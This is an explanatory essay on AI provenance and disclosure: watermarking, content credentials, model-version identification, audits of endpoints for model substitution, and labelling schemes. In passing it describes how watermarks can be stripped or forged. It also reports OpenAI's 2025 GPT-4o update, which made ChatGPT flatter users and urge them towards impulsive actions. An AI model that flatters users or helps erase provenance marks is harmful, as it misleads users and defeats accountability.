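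This makes the register the weak point, because someone has to run it for as long as a dispute might arise, and the investigator has to know which register to check. The EU Code leaves registers optional. Freshfields' *EU AI Act Unpacked #33* (2026) notes that the Code's first draft had required fingerprinting and logging "where necessary".

Signatories must offer a detector for their own marks, usually free of charge, but a fact-checker with a suspicious picture now has to try one company's detector after another. By 2 February 2027, signatories must make their watermark detectors work together, for example through a shared service or a public signpost in the content that shows which detector to use.

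Watermarks can fail under attack too. Zhao and colleagues showed in 2023 that adding noise to a marked image and having a generative model clean it up removes many invisible watermarks with little visible change to the picture. An attacker may also be able to copy a watermark onto a picture that the provider's system never made, which could lead an investigator to the wrong company. People who run a downloadable model on their own computers can often switch the marking off. From 2027, California addresses part of this problem by barring websites from knowingly offering generative systems that don't add the required disclosures. A provider that knows a licensee has disabled the disclosures must, within 72 hours, end the licence or notify the licensee, but it has no duty to check whether licensees have done so.

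Plain text is the hardest case. It has no metadata, so the Code accepts a single mark for it, and a watermark in text has to lie in the choice of words. In a scheme that Kirchenbauer and colleagues published in 2023, the model treats a random half of its vocabulary as "green" at each step and leans towards green words. A detector that knows the rule counts them. Human writing should be about half green, so if G of T tokens (words or pieces of words) are green, the score is

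z = (G − T/2) / √(T/4)

The score is the number of standard deviations by which the count of green tokens exceeds chance. Suppose the model's preference for green tokens raises their share to 60%. A text of 50 tokens then scores about 1.4, and one human-written text in 13 would score that high by chance. At 200 tokens the score is 2.8, which about one human-written text in 430 would reach by chance. At 800 tokens it is 5.7, and chance is practically ruled out. Paraphrasing pulls the green share back towards half, so a reworded text must be longer to reach the same score.

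The Code doesn't prescribe this scheme, but it addresses the same problem by requiring signatories to watermark free-form text only if it is longer than 200 tokens. The email in which the surveyor's agent asked about the boiler would probably have no mark. DLA Piper notes that even for longer texts, providers may restrict the detector to verified experts because text watermarks are unreliable. The house buyer might therefore be unable to run the check, and a positive result from a detector like the one above would show only that a particular provider's system had probably written some of the words.

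A survey report sent as a PDF can hold a full Content Credential, but if someone copies the paragraph about the back wall into an email, the credential doesn't go with it.

### What platforms keep and show

Audits from 2025 suggest that platforms often failed to show viewers a provenance record even when it was intact. Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception, published 516 AI-generated posts on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube, and found that the platforms labelled only about 30% of them correctly. In October 2025, The Washington Post uploaded a video made with OpenAI's Sora, which carried a Content Credential, to eight platforms. Only YouTube told users that the video wasn't real, and it put the notice in the description.

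These audits measured what platforms displayed, not what metadata they kept. A platform might keep the metadata and show no label, or use it to label the post and then discard it. One video is also a very small sample. But Indicator's figure is too low for sampling to plausibly explain, and its test included platforms whose owners had publicly backed the C2PA standard. Both audits came before the marking duties in Europe and California took effect, so they show what platforms did when labelling was largely voluntary.

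California will soon require online platforms to preserve and display provenance data. An analysis by the California State Assembly describes the state's plan as labelling AI content "fake", labelling a good deal of real content "real", and displaying both labels prominently online. California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 853* (2025) imposes the display duties from 1 January 2027 on social media, file-sharing and mass messaging platforms and on search engines with more than two million monthly users. These companies must look for standard provenance data, show users which AI system or camera it identifies, and let them inspect the rest. They may not knowingly strip the data where keeping it is technically feasible. From 2028, new cameras, phones and voice recorders must embed the maker, the device and the time by default.

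Another law, AB 2713, received final approval on 30 September, according to GovBuddy (2026). In CalMatters' summary, the bill has platforms tell users whether provenance data is embedded in the content, attached to it or "otherwise associated" with it. That wording seems to cover records that a platform finds in a register through a watermark, which are the records that survive a screenshot.

### The privacy cost of richer records

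The more a record contains, the more it can expose about the person who made the file, especially if it includes their prompts. Someone who asks for a picture to explain a diagnosis to their children may not want the diagnosis stored in the file. C2PA warns that prompts can contain personal data and says software should get the author's consent before embedding them. Companies similarly worry about exposing trade secrets.

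Less obvious fields can also reveal personal information. From 2029, Californian records must include whether the AI system is primarily an assistive technology, a tool for people with disabilities. If someone posts a picture from a personal account, that field could reveal that they are disabled, even though it contains no name. A stranger can learn little from a unique identifier, but a company can learn a lot if it can match the identifier to an account, as can a government that can make the company do so. China's measures go further. Under Article 9, a provider may supply content without a visible label at a user's request, but it must keep logs for at least six months, including who received the content.

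One reply is that most of what an investigator wants, such as the model version, the type of operation and the altered part of the picture, describes the AI's work rather than the user. The EU Code likewise encourages richer metadata that leaves out private and commercially sensitive information. If a user asks to add personal details, the Code recommends storing them separately from the AI record.

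Another is that people can choose what to reveal and remove it later. CAWG gives the example of a human rights defender who films violence at a protest and records her identity in the file. The organisation that receives the footage verifies it and removes her identity before publishing. The published record still shows that something has been removed, so viewers are not misled. This works as long as a careful organisation handles the file before anyone else does. California's law requires a person's consent before a provider's checking tool may display their personal information, and they must first be warned that the information can't be retracted from copies already in circulation.

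The better compromise is probably to put an identifier in the picture's record and the sensitive details in a file the provider keeps. A stranger who found the surveyor's photograph would then learn that an AI tool had altered it, and where. The buyer's lawyer could use the identifier to ask for the prompt and the customer's name. This works only if the provider has kept them, and the disclosure rules in California's Act require the identifier but not a log.

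## Which model and which version

If someone asked which AI wrote the passage about the back wall, the surveyor would probably name a product, such as ChatGPT or Claude. An investigator would then know which company to contact but little about the cause of the error, because the models behind a product change, and the same model can behave differently for two customers on the same day.

### What a model name can refer to

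Providers' names vary a lot in precision:

- A product is what people buy or open, such as ChatGPT.
- A family is a group of related models. GPT-6 includes Astra, Sol, Terra and Luna, which don't even accept the same settings. According to OpenAI, Luna can run with its reasoning switched off and Astra cannot.
- An alias is a name that the provider can point at one model today and another next month. According to OpenAI's *Changelog*, a request for "gpt-5.6" goes to a model called "gpt-5.6-sol".
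- A snapshot is a single release that the provider undertakes not to alter. Many have a date in the name, as in "claude-sonnet-4-5-20250929".
- A single set of weights is a model version in the strict sense. Providers often store weights at lower precision to save memory, which they call quantisation. The result is a different set of numbers, though it may go on sale under the old name.

A model name's form doesn't reveal whether it is an alias or a fixed snapshot. In Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning*, "claude-sonnet-4-5" is an alias for the latest dated snapshot, while "claude-sonnet-4-6" is a fixed snapshot. Some aliases also depend on the user's account. According to Anthropic, the "best" setting in Claude Code, its programming tool, selects a Fable model for accounts with access to one and otherwise the same model as the "opus" setting. Two colleagues with identical settings could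 therefore be using different models.

### Why the weights do not settle the output

An output depends on four things:

y = f(w, c, x, r)

Here y is the output, w the weights, c the configuration, x the input, and r the random draws the software makes while generating the output. The configuration is everything set up in advance except the weights. It includes the system prompt (standing instructions the model receives before the user's words), the tools, the safety filters and the software that runs the model.

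The random draws come in because a language model doesn't choose words itself. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software draws one by lot. A setting called temperature, T, makes the lottery more or less lopsided. If the model gives token i the probability p_i, the software draws it with probability

q_i = p_i^(1/T) / Σ_j p_j^(1/T)

At a temperature (T) of 1, suppose the only candidates for the next word are "damp" at 60% and "dry" at 40%. The software would then write "damp" 69% of the time at T = 0.5 and 55% of the time at T = 2. With the same weights and the same notes, it could write "damp" in one draft and "dry" in the next.

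*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) tested two open models, whose weights anyone can download, set to always choose the most likely token, which should remove randomness from their answers. Over 100 questions, the answers from commercial services never exactly matched those from the researchers' own copies. The researchers attributed this to graphics chips, whose arithmetic is not perfectly repeatable, and to differences in the services' software. Once one token differs, the rest of the answer can differ too.

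Some products also have a router, software that decides which model answers each request, so which weights are used depends on the input. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in ChatGPT in August 2025, a router chose between a quick model and a slower reasoning model.

The surveyor, the firm and the provider can each see different parts of this:

| | User (the surveyor) | Deployer (the firm) | Provider |
|---|---|---|---|
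| Weights | Product name, perhaps a version from a menu | The model ID, if its software calls the model directly | The exact weights |
| Configuration | Settings shown in the app | Its own system prompt, tools and settings | Its own router, filters and serving software, plus whatever the deployer sends |
| Input | What the surveyor typed and uploaded | The full request, if it keeps a copy | The full request, if it keeps logs |
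| Random draws | Nothing | Usually nothing | Could record them |

A firm that only buys chatbot subscriptions knows little more than its surveyor does. Intermediary companies can hide even the model ID. In *Which version of GPT-40 is used in Replit's AI integrations?*, a developer had to ask the software platform Replit whether it used a fixed snapshot of GPT-4o or the moving alias, because the project might stop working with the alias. The house buyer has only the finished report and can't see anything listed in the table.

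### New weights under an old name: GPT-4o in April 2025

In 2023, Chen, Zaharia and Zou measured changes of this kind by comparing the March and June versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and found large shifts on some tasks. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the best-documented case, an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT noticeably more eager to please. ChatGPT flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions.

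OpenAI had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping the flattery in check. Some expert testers thought the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI launched it because the automated tests looked good and the small group of users who tried it liked it. For the next few days, "GPT-4o" in ChatGPT meant several different things:

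| Date in 2025 | What answered as "GPT-4o" |
|---|---|
| Until 24 April | Old weights |
| 24–25 April | Old or new weights, as the update spread |
| 25–27 April | New weights |
| From late on 27 April | New weights with a revised system prompt |
| 28–29 April | New or old weights, during a rollback that took about 24 hours |
| After the rollback | Old weights |

A chat log from 28 April that names only "GPT-4o" could come from either set of weights. The date helps identify which, but it isn't enough for logs from the days when OpenAI was switching over. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reports that 500 million people use ChatGPT each week, so many conversations from those days can't be matched to a version by name and date alone.

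OpenAI had expected the effect to be subtle, so it had not announced the update. It had made five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT in about a year without changing the model's name. OpenAI conceded that its release notes lacked detail, and promised to announce even subtle updates from then on and to explain their known limitations.

### Worse answers from the same weights: Claude in 2025 and 2026

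Users complained in August and September 2025 that Claude had got worse, and Anthropic traced the problem to three bugs in the systems that run its models. One bug sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer documents. Another occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. The third affected the step that picks the next token, so the software sometimes skipped the most likely one.

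In an incident that Anthropic closed on 17 September 2025, infrastructure bugs made some of Claude's answers worse. The weights stayed the same throughout, so an accurate version number would not have helped anyone tell good answers from bad. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) reports that, in the worst hour, 16% of requests for Sonnet 4 went to the wrong servers. The model name, weights and date were the same for those requests as for the rest. Anthropic runs Claude on three kinds of hardware, so an investigator needed to know which machine had answered, and no customer could see that. Anthropic's public incident report, *Model output quality* (2025), shows that one of the bugs also affected a much older model, Claude Opus 3.

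Something similar happened in the spring of 2026, this time in the product. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) reported that three changes to Claude Code, which affected different users at different times, had lowered its quality without changing the model's weights or the service that developers call directly. Willison (2026), a software developer and blogger, described one of them. Anthropic meant to clear the model's older thinking once when a user returned to a session after an hour away, but a bug kept clearing it at every turn, which made Claude seem forgetful and repetitive. Anthropic had fixed all three problems by version 2.1.116 of Claude Code, so anyone deciding which work to check again would need to know the version of the app rather than the version of the model.

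All this comes from the companies' own accounts of their own failures, and outsiders could not have reconstructed most of it.

### Testing a service from outside

Outsiders can test whether a service runs the model it names. A company could profit by charging for a large model and answering with a small one. The basic method is to send the same prompts to the service and to a trusted copy of the model, then compare the answers. Because a model can answer the same prompt differently each time, the comparison has to be statistical.

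Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, did it this way:

1. They collected about ten answers per prompt from each source, for 20 to 25 prompts.
2. They scored how alike two answers to the same prompt were by counting the positions at which both had the same token or character.
3. They computed D = S(ref, ref) + S(service, service) − 2 × S(ref, service), where each S is an average similarity, either within one pile or between the two.
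4. They checked how often a D that large would arise by chance if both piles came from the same source. If the answer was less than 5%, they concluded that the sources differed.

If two answers from the same pile match at 12 positions on average, and two from different piles match at 10, then D = 12 + 12 − 20 = 4. If both piles came from the same source, D would be around zero.

The test's median detection rate for quantised and watermarked copies was 77.4%. It caught every swap to a completely different model, except between some members of Meta's Llama family, where it caught about three in four. Gao and colleagues then tested 31 commercial endpoints for Llama models (an endpoint is one model as one company serves it) in the summer of 2024, at a cost of no more than a dollar per audit. Eleven endpoints differed from the weights Meta had published, some by as much as an entirely different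 model would.

An endpoint can fail the rank-based uniformity test even if its provider has not cheated. In *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025) found one service that failed every time because it left out the space at the start of each answer. When they put the space back, the failure rate fell to 21%.

Their own test needs only one answer per prompt from the service. It ranks that answer among 100 from the reference copy by how predictable its words are. If the service is running the same model as the reference copy, the ranks are spread evenly. Averaged over every possible share of substituted traffic, the test caught heavily quantised 4-bit copies 39% to 64% of the time. It caught 8-bit copies of two of the three models about 5% of the time, which is no better than the false-alarm rate it allows.

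A dishonest company can also use a substitute model for only some requests. Cai and colleagues found that when a quantised copy supplied only 20% of the answers, the test from Gao and colleagues did no better than chance. Asking the model what it is doesn't work either. Models could generally give their family and developer but not their size or precision, and a system prompt that identified the model as Llama was often enough to produce a false answer.

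### The trouble with honest variation

Papers from 2026 report that these tests can wrongly flag honest companies. In *CertClaim*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran one open model, Qwen3.5-27B, in nine configurations that a provider might legitimately choose, and audited it with six published tests. Every test rejected the honest service in at least one configuration. Three of the tests, including the two just described, rejected it in every audit when the researchers switched reasoning off.

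Lu and colleagues also measured how far the model's behaviour moved from the default. Three honest configurations moved it by 4.6 to 13.5 standardised units, while three altered versions of the weights, including a 4-bit copy and one with its refusals removed, moved it by only 1.7 to 3.1. So a test loose enough to accept the honest configurations would also accept the altered weights. Collecting more data makes false accusations more likely, because the honest configurations really do differ from the default and a larger sample makes that difference easier to detect.

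Their remedy is to include a list of permitted configurations in the claim. The provider counts as honest if at least one configuration on the list explains all the evidence. With their own evidence on Qwen3.5-27B, this cut false accusations from 68.6% to 1.4%. But somebody has to write the list, so a checkable claim about a model has to cover its configuration too.

*API-TAIL* (2026), from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, presents a different test for whether an endpoint is serving the named model. The test first finds the temperature that best fits the whole batch of answers, which accounts for much of the variation that occurs without any substitution. It then counts the answers that still look odd for the named model. On 26 real endpoints that the company judged honest, the false-alarm rate never exceeded 6.9%. When the company made the same allowance for variation in two older tests,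 they caught none of the cases in which 10% of requests went to a substitute.

The table gives the new test's detection rates for Qwen3.8-27B, with 200 ordinary requests per audit.

| Substitute | 5% of requests swapped | 10% swapped | 25% swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, another company's model | 94% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash, a smaller sibling | 69% | 99% | 100% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, the previous release, from an outside company | 19% | 69% | 98% |
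| Qwen3.6-27B, the previous release, from its developer | 0% | 0% | 7% |

The last two rows are for the same release from two hosts, so the large gap between them presumably comes from how each host runs it. The test is very good at detecting another company's model, but much less reliable at determining whether a service is running this version or the previous one, which an investigator would often need to know.

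An agent's choice among tools that do the same job can also help identify its model. *AgentProv* (2026) reports that a test based on these choices told apart the models in all 630 pairs tested. But this was one of the six tests that wrongly flagged an honest service in Lu and colleagues' audit, because a new system prompt can change which tools a model chooses.

### What audits of resellers found

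Unofficial resellers may not supply the model they advertise. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, found 17 such services selling access to models such as GPT-5 without documenting where they got it, and 187 research papers that had used these services. They audited 24 endpoints from three of the services with a fingerprinting tool, which sends a few chosen questions and matches the answers to a database of known models. Eleven endpoints matched a different model from the one advertised. At two services, the model sold as GPT-5 appeared to be GLM-4-9B, a small open model.

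When the researchers tested the tool on services they had set up themselves, it gave false alarms 3% of the time. At that rate, 24 honest endpoints would produce fewer than one false alarm on average. The true rate may be higher, because Lu and colleagues found that this tool, like others, flagged honest services after a change of settings.

When the three services claimed to sell Gemini 2.5 Flash, what they provided matched that model. Yet on questions from a medical licensing exam, the model scored 84% through Google's own service and about 37% through each of the three. Zhang and colleagues could not establish why. A paper that reported either score for "Gemini 2.5 Flash" would have named the right model, as far as the evidence showed, but readers would not have known which behaviour to expect.

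These methods all need a reference to compare against. Anyone with the hardware can run a reference copy of an open model. For a closed model, the only reference is the provider's own service, so an auditor can use it to check a reseller but has nothing independent to check the provider against. The best substitute is to save answers and compare them with later ones, as Gao and colleagues suggest. Someone who had saved enough ChatGPT answers in early April 2025 could have shown that something had changed by the end of the month, but not whether it was the weights or the system prompt.

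Hardware could give firmer proof, because some chips have a sealed area that can certify which weights and software are running inside it. Cai and colleagues found that this reduced total throughput by less than 3% on a busy server. The provider has to agree to use this feature, and users have to trust the chip maker instead of the provider.

### What providers promise

Anthropic states that it does not update the "weights or configuration" of an existing model ID. On the same page, it warns that the request router, safety classifiers and sampling logic can change, and that an infrastructure update is "the most likely cause" of unexpected differences. The promise therefore covers the weights, but its narrow use of "configuration" leaves out the parts that failed in 2025.

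OpenAI tells developers that snapshots let them lock in a version of a model so that its behaviour stays consistent. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists only one entry under "snapshots and aliases" for that model, the undated "gpt-6-astra". OpenAI calls it a snapshot, so it is probably fixed, but developers have no dated name to choose instead.

Developers can't always find the answers they need in change notes. In *Where can I check the model alias updates?*, a developer asked when "gpt-4o" had started pointing to its August 2024 snapshot, and one reply offered a list of what each alias pointed to. In *Clarification needed*, another developer had seen a notice that the August 2025 snapshot of GPT-5 mini would shut down on 10 December 2026, but could not tell from it whether the alias would be shut down too.

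Snapshots don't stay available for long. In *Model deprecations*, Anthropic promises customers at least 60 days' notice before it retires a public model. It retired Claude Opus 4.1 exactly one year after the snapshot's date of 5 August 2025. Requests to a retired model fail, and Anthropic acknowledges that researchers lose the chance to make comparisons. It has committed to preserving the weights and hopes to make old models available again some day. A defect in a house may go unnoticed for years, so by the time of a dispute, the provider could well be the only one with access to the version the surveyor used.

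Developers are also losing some control over the configuration. Anthropic removed the temperature setting from the version of its interface dated 21 October 2026, so developers on that version can no longer reduce the randomness of the model's output. Anthropic does publish one part of the configuration, the system prompts that its Claude apps use.

Automatic switching between models makes the record harder to keep. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5* points developers to a setting that retries a request on another Claude model when a safety filter refuses it. A firm that uses the setting would have to record which model answered each request, not just which model it asked for.

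### Whether to name the version

The best argument for naming versions is that it helps a firm find the work a faulty version may have affected. Suppose the surveying firm produced 600 reports last year, and the provider announces that one version tended to drop sentences from long notes. If the firm recorded versions, it might have to recheck only 40 reports, whereas with only the product name it would have to recheck all 600 or risk leaving errors in them. Recording versions also lets an investigator rerun the surveyor's notes through the same model while it is still available, and lets regulators compare how often different releases fail.

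A version number means nothing to most readers, and few ask for it. That is a good reason to leave it off the cover of the report, but it has little bearing on what the firm should keep in its files. Unlike "the best model available", a statement that a particular snapshot wrote a particular paragraph on 3 March stays true after the provider retires the snapshot, even if nobody can rerun it, so the complaint that version numbers go stale is weaker than it looks.

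Products that combine several models are harder to identify. One report might involve a model that transcribes the surveyor's dictation, another that drafts the text and a third that checks it, with a router directing requests to them. A full list would be long, and the firm may not know what belongs on it. A request number is more practical and works like the identifier in a picture's record. The firm stores the number with the time, and the provider logs the models and settings used for that request.

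Providers may reasonably want to keep their routing rules and system prompts secret. They could still issue a code that changes whenever the weights or configuration change and reveals nothing else. Anyone could then see whether two outputs came from the same setup, and the provider could tell an investigator which setup the code refers to. In November 2023 OpenAI began adding a similar code, which it called a system fingerprint, to some responses for developers.

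The security worry is that attackers who know the model can go straight to tricks that work on it. But the fingerprinting tool in Zhang and colleagues' controlled trial was right 96% of the time, so an attacker who can send questions to a service can probably find out which model it runs. Secrecy protects more when the attacker sees only finished text, and a firm can preserve that protection by keeping the version number in its own records rather than in a published file.

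California's rule on recording the version doesn't cover text such as the surveyor's report. For text, the firm can record only what the provider shows it, which in an ordinary chat window may be just "GPT-4o". So the duty to record the version and configuration has to start with the provider.

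## What the AI did and what people checked

Even if the buyer knew which model version the surveyor had used, they would not know what the model had contributed to the report. A process disclosure can list the steps AI performed, estimate how much of the result came from AI, and describe the human review. A phrase like "AI-assisted" does not distinguish between these three kinds of information.

### Steps, share and review

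Suppose the firm sends out two reports. The chatbot writes the whole of the first from the surveyor's dictated notes, and the surveyor checks every line against the notes and photographs. The surveyor writes the second, has the chatbot tidy the grammar, and sends it off without rereading it. The number of AI mistakes that reach each buyer is

m = e × (1 − c)

where e is the number of mistakes the AI introduces and c is the share of them that the review catches. If the chatbot makes ten mistakes in the first report and the surveyor catches nine, one gets through. If it makes two in the second, both get through. The numbers are only illustrative, but they show why the share of AI text is a poor guide to risk. A smaller share may reduce e, but a reader can't work out c from it.

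The share is also hard to measure. In the first report, the chatbot may have written 95% of the words while the surveyor made all the observations. In the second, it may have deleted only the word "damp", which is 0.05% of a 2,000-word report but the part the buyer most needed. AI's part in a text can also be graded without counting words. *What Influences Readers’ and Writers’ Perceived Necessity of AI Disclosure?* (Fang, Wen and Lee, 2026) considers how replaceable, effortful, intentional and direct the use of AI was.

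Steps are easier to report because people generally know what they asked the AI to do, though they may not know everything it changed. A surveyor who asked a chatbot to improve the grammar of a report would disclose "grammar correction" in good faith, even if the chatbot had also dropped a sentence.

The European Commission counts a text as reviewed only if someone with relevant knowledge and professional judgement has deliberately examined its substance and, at the very least, checked the facts. Spell-checking, automated review and cursory approval don't count. If AI makes substantive changes to a text after an editor has signed it off, the Commission treats the result as unreviewed. A useful statement about review would therefore identify the version the reviewer read, which C2PA's optional "human_validated" label does not do.

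The first draft of the EU's Code of Practice would have required deployers who rely on human review to record the approval date and a reference to the approved version. The final Code requires them to identify who holds editorial responsibility and to document how they organise reviews, but Freshfields notes that they need not record each review. This spares a busy newsroom a lot of paperwork, but a publisher could follow the Code and still be unable to show that anyone had read a particular article.

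### The distinction that the EU dropped

The EU nearly required labels to show the degree of AI involvement. In December 2025, Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, in *First Draft Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, proposed two categories for deepfakes and for published text on matters of public interest:

- "Fully AI-generated" content was "fully and autonomously generated by the AI system without human authored authentic content".
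- "AI-assisted" content had "mixed human and AI involvement". For images, audio and video, AI also had to affect something like the meaning, factual accuracy or emotional tone. For text, it had to be a case where AI "substantially impacts the content".

The drafters' examples of "AI-assisted" content included replacing a face, removing an object and summarising a person's text. They also included small changes with large effects, such as removing background noise so that an interviewee seems to be somewhere else, so this was not a category for harmless help. Both categories needed a label, and the icon would show which one applied. The drafters also planned an interactive icon that people could click to see exactly what AI had made or changed.

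The second draft, in March 2026, had no such categories. The European Commission's *Commission publishes second draft of Code of Practice on Marking and Labelling* (2026) said the drafters had "completely removed" the taxonomy, and described the new draft as more flexible and less burdensome. Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues (2026), in *Second Draft Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, explained that they had made elements of the first draft voluntary where they went beyond the AI Act. This reasoning is consistent with removing the taxonomy, since Article 50(4) imposes the same duty whether AI generated or manipulated the content. The second draft still let deployers add a few words about the type of involvement, such as "Manipulated with AI", and a second layer with details.

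AI Central's *What Counts as AI-Generated?* argued, less charitably, that the Commission had tried and failed to define the most important boundary in the scheme. It compared a photographer who uses generative AI to remove a power line from a landscape with a propagandist who uses it to fabricate a picture of a politician. The newsletter complained that the Code now left deployers, the people it was meant to govern, to decide where the label belongs.

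That criticism conflates when a label is necessary with what it should tell people. Removing the taxonomy mainly affected what the label would tell people, because the first draft also required a label for "AI-assisted" content. The Commission's Guidelines later gave deployers and providers more help in deciding when a label is necessary, although Garina expected that distinguishing deepfakes from ordinary editing would still require case-by-case judgement.

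The Commission says providers must add machine-readable marks when AI changes the meaning, style or intent of content. Transcribing a conversation needs no mark, nor does standard editing such as removing dust spots from a photograph. Summarising a text does need one, as does removing an object from a photograph if this changes what the picture conveys.

This test is sensible but hard for software to apply. Removing the wheelbarrow from the surveyor's photograph would probably change nothing of substance, but painting over the damp patch behind it changes a great deal. The editing tool has no record that the picture is evidence about a wall, so its provider would probably be safest marking every object removal.

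The final Code still leaves out the taxonomy, but deployers can choose to make the distinction. The European Commission's *EU Icons for labelling AI-generated content* offers a "Fully AI-Generated" icon, a "Partially AI-Modified" icon and a basic icon that indicates only that AI was involved. One of its examples of partial modification is a real photograph of an empty apartment with furniture added by AI. Deployers may use any of these icons or an equivalent label of their own.

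### Three hard cases

Suppose the surveying firm publishes an article about the town's flood risk, and nobody has reviewed it well enough for the firm to omit a label. The table shows how the first draft and the current icons would classify the article, depending on how the firm made it.

| How the firm made the article | First draft of the Code | Closest current icon |
|---|---|---|
| The surveyor wrote it and a chatbot rewrote it | AI-assisted | Partially AI-Modified |
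| A chatbot drafted it and the surveyor rewrote it | AI-assisted | Basic icon |
| One AI agent did the research, another wrote, a third edited, and a manager approved the result | Fully AI-generated | Fully AI-Generated, if the approval was a formality |

The first draft would have given the same label to a human text rewritten by AI and an AI text rewritten by a human, although the two can contain different kinds of errors. If the surveyor writes first, the facts come from the surveyor, and a checker can look for errors the chatbot introduced by comparing the two versions. If the chatbot writes first, it may invent a flood in 1987, and the surveyor may polish the sentence without removing the flood. Comparing the versions would not reveal that error, so the checker has to go back to the sources.

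The icons separate these cases, but only because the chatbot's draft has no specific icon. The draft isn't fully AI-generated, because the surveyor added writing to it. It doesn't fit the other icon either, because that one is for existing human work that AI then modified.

Calling the agents' article "fully AI-generated" is accurate but not very helpful. An investigator would want to know which agent introduced an error and what the manager looked at before approving the article. For example, the research agent may have cited twelve sources, of which the manager opened two. Under the Commission's definition, adding an AI reviewer does not make up for limited human review. Its examples of inadequate review include articles that a second AI system edits and a person then checks only for grammar. If a fourth agent substantively reworked the approved article for the firm's newsletter, even a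 careful review by the manager would not cover the text that readers saw.

The "Fully AI-Generated" icon also combines how much of the content AI made with whether a person reviewed it. It is for content with no human-created elements "or human editorial control (apart from prompting)". So a deepfake video made entirely by AI would seem to qualify only for the basic icon if an editor had carefully checked it.

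Even the word "prompting" is ambiguous. If the surveyor dictates three pages of observations and asks for a report, the notes could count as a prompt, which would make the report fully AI-generated, or as human-authored content, which would make it a modified human work.

### Naming the tasks

Some professions name the tasks that AI performed instead of grading how much it was involved. In research, many journals already use CRediT, a list of 14 roles such as data analysis and writing the original draft, to record what each author did. In 2025 Suchikova and colleagues proposed a counterpart for AI called GAIDeT, the Generative AI Delegation Taxonomy. Authors select the tasks they delegated, at stages from developing the idea to editing the manuscript, and produce a statement that lists the tasks and the tool. *The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure (AID) Framework* (Weaver, 2024) introduced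 another disclosure scheme for education and research.

Journals usually ask for less. The standard statement from Elsevier, a large scientific publisher, has blanks for the tool and the reason for using it. Elsevier doesn't ask authors to declare basic grammar and spelling checks, and Springer Nature exempts AI copy-editing of text that people wrote.

A stated reason for using AI can be too vague to be useful. The Online Learning Consortium objected to a disclosure that AI had helped "draft and refine" a text, because the phrase could mean anything from small grammar fixes to writing whole paragraphs. It wanted authors to add, for example, whether AI had worked on several drafts.

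A bigger weakness of the statements is that they don't show how much review took place. GAIDeT's template includes an assurance that the tasks were under full human supervision, and Elsevier's includes an assurance that the authors reviewed and edited the content as needed. Authors fill in the task but don't describe the review, so the assurances are the same whether they spent a week checking the work or ten minutes.

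The University of Rochester's *Guidelines for Transparency of GenAI Use in Research* (2026) go further. One of the university's templates has researchers describe how they modified the AI's output. Where AI did a great deal, such as generating data or constructing whole arguments, the university recommends a lab notebook containing the prompts, context documents, outputs, model versions and times. The notebook would let a colleague retrace much of the work, though few readers of the paper would look at it.

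Programmers on the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, add short tags to each change they submit. Under rules the project adopted around the start of 2026, a contribution made with an AI assistant should carry an "Assisted-by" tag with the assistant's name and model version. Ordinary tools such as text editors don't belong in the tag. An AI agent may not add the "Signed-off-by" tag, which a person uses to certify their right to submit the code.

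The tag doesn't show which lines the AI wrote. A companion guideline therefore asks kernel contributors to describe which parts a tool affected, what prompts they used if a few prompts produced most of the code, and how they tested the result. It exempts trivial help, such as spelling fixes and the completion of variable names, but covers a file that AI wrote and a person then cleaned up by hand. The EU's set has no separate icon for an AI draft that a person rewrote.

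News organisations have to explain what the AI did and what people checked in a line or two that any reader can follow. Nielsen Norman Group's *When Should You Disclose AI Use?* reproduces a good example from KXAN, an American television station affiliated with NBC. KXAN told readers that its journalists had gathered all the facts, AI had helped convert the article "into this format", and staff had edited and approved it. This covers the human contribution, the AI's task and the review, without an estimate of how much AI text there was. Gannett, the publisher of USA Today, has used notices stating that AI was used only for the summary at the top of an article and that a journalist reviewed it.

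| Scheme | What it names | Who declares it | What an outsider can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAIDeT | Tasks and tool | The authors | The finished paper, but not who did each task |
| Elsevier's statement | Tool and reason | The authors | The same |
| Linux kernel rules | Assistant and model version, and ideally the parts affected, prompts and tests | The person submitting the code | The code and any tests they can repeat, but not whether the description is complete |
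| KXAN's notice | Who gathered the facts, what AI did and who approved the result | The newsroom | Many of the facts, but not who gathered or approved them |

In every case the person or organisation that used the AI writes the disclosure, and outsiders can check the product much better than the process. The kernel is easier to check because its code and much of the discussion about it are public, so other programmers can find a fault whether or not they believe the tag. A reader of KXAN's article can call a source. The house buyer could hire another surveyor to look at the wall, but that would cost about as much as the first survey.

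Recording all this takes time, and a quick brainstorming session with a chatbot shouldn't require much paperwork. Washington and Lee University's *A Framework for AI Transparency* (2026) describes a compromise for teaching staff, developed by EDUCAUSE, an association for technology in higher education. The compromise defines four levels of AI use, and the level determines whether a teacher should keep an internal record and whether to share it with students.

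### Disclosing only what matters

Another way to limit the burden is to disclose AI use only when it is material, meaning that it would change the audience's judgement or could mislead them. Advertising law has long worked this way. In 1983, the US Federal Trade Commission described a material claim or omission as one likely to affect a consumer's choice of product or conduct towards it. The European Commission points out that AI may be an essential characteristic of a service such as virtual coaching, in which case EU consumer law requires the trader to disclose it before the customer signs up.

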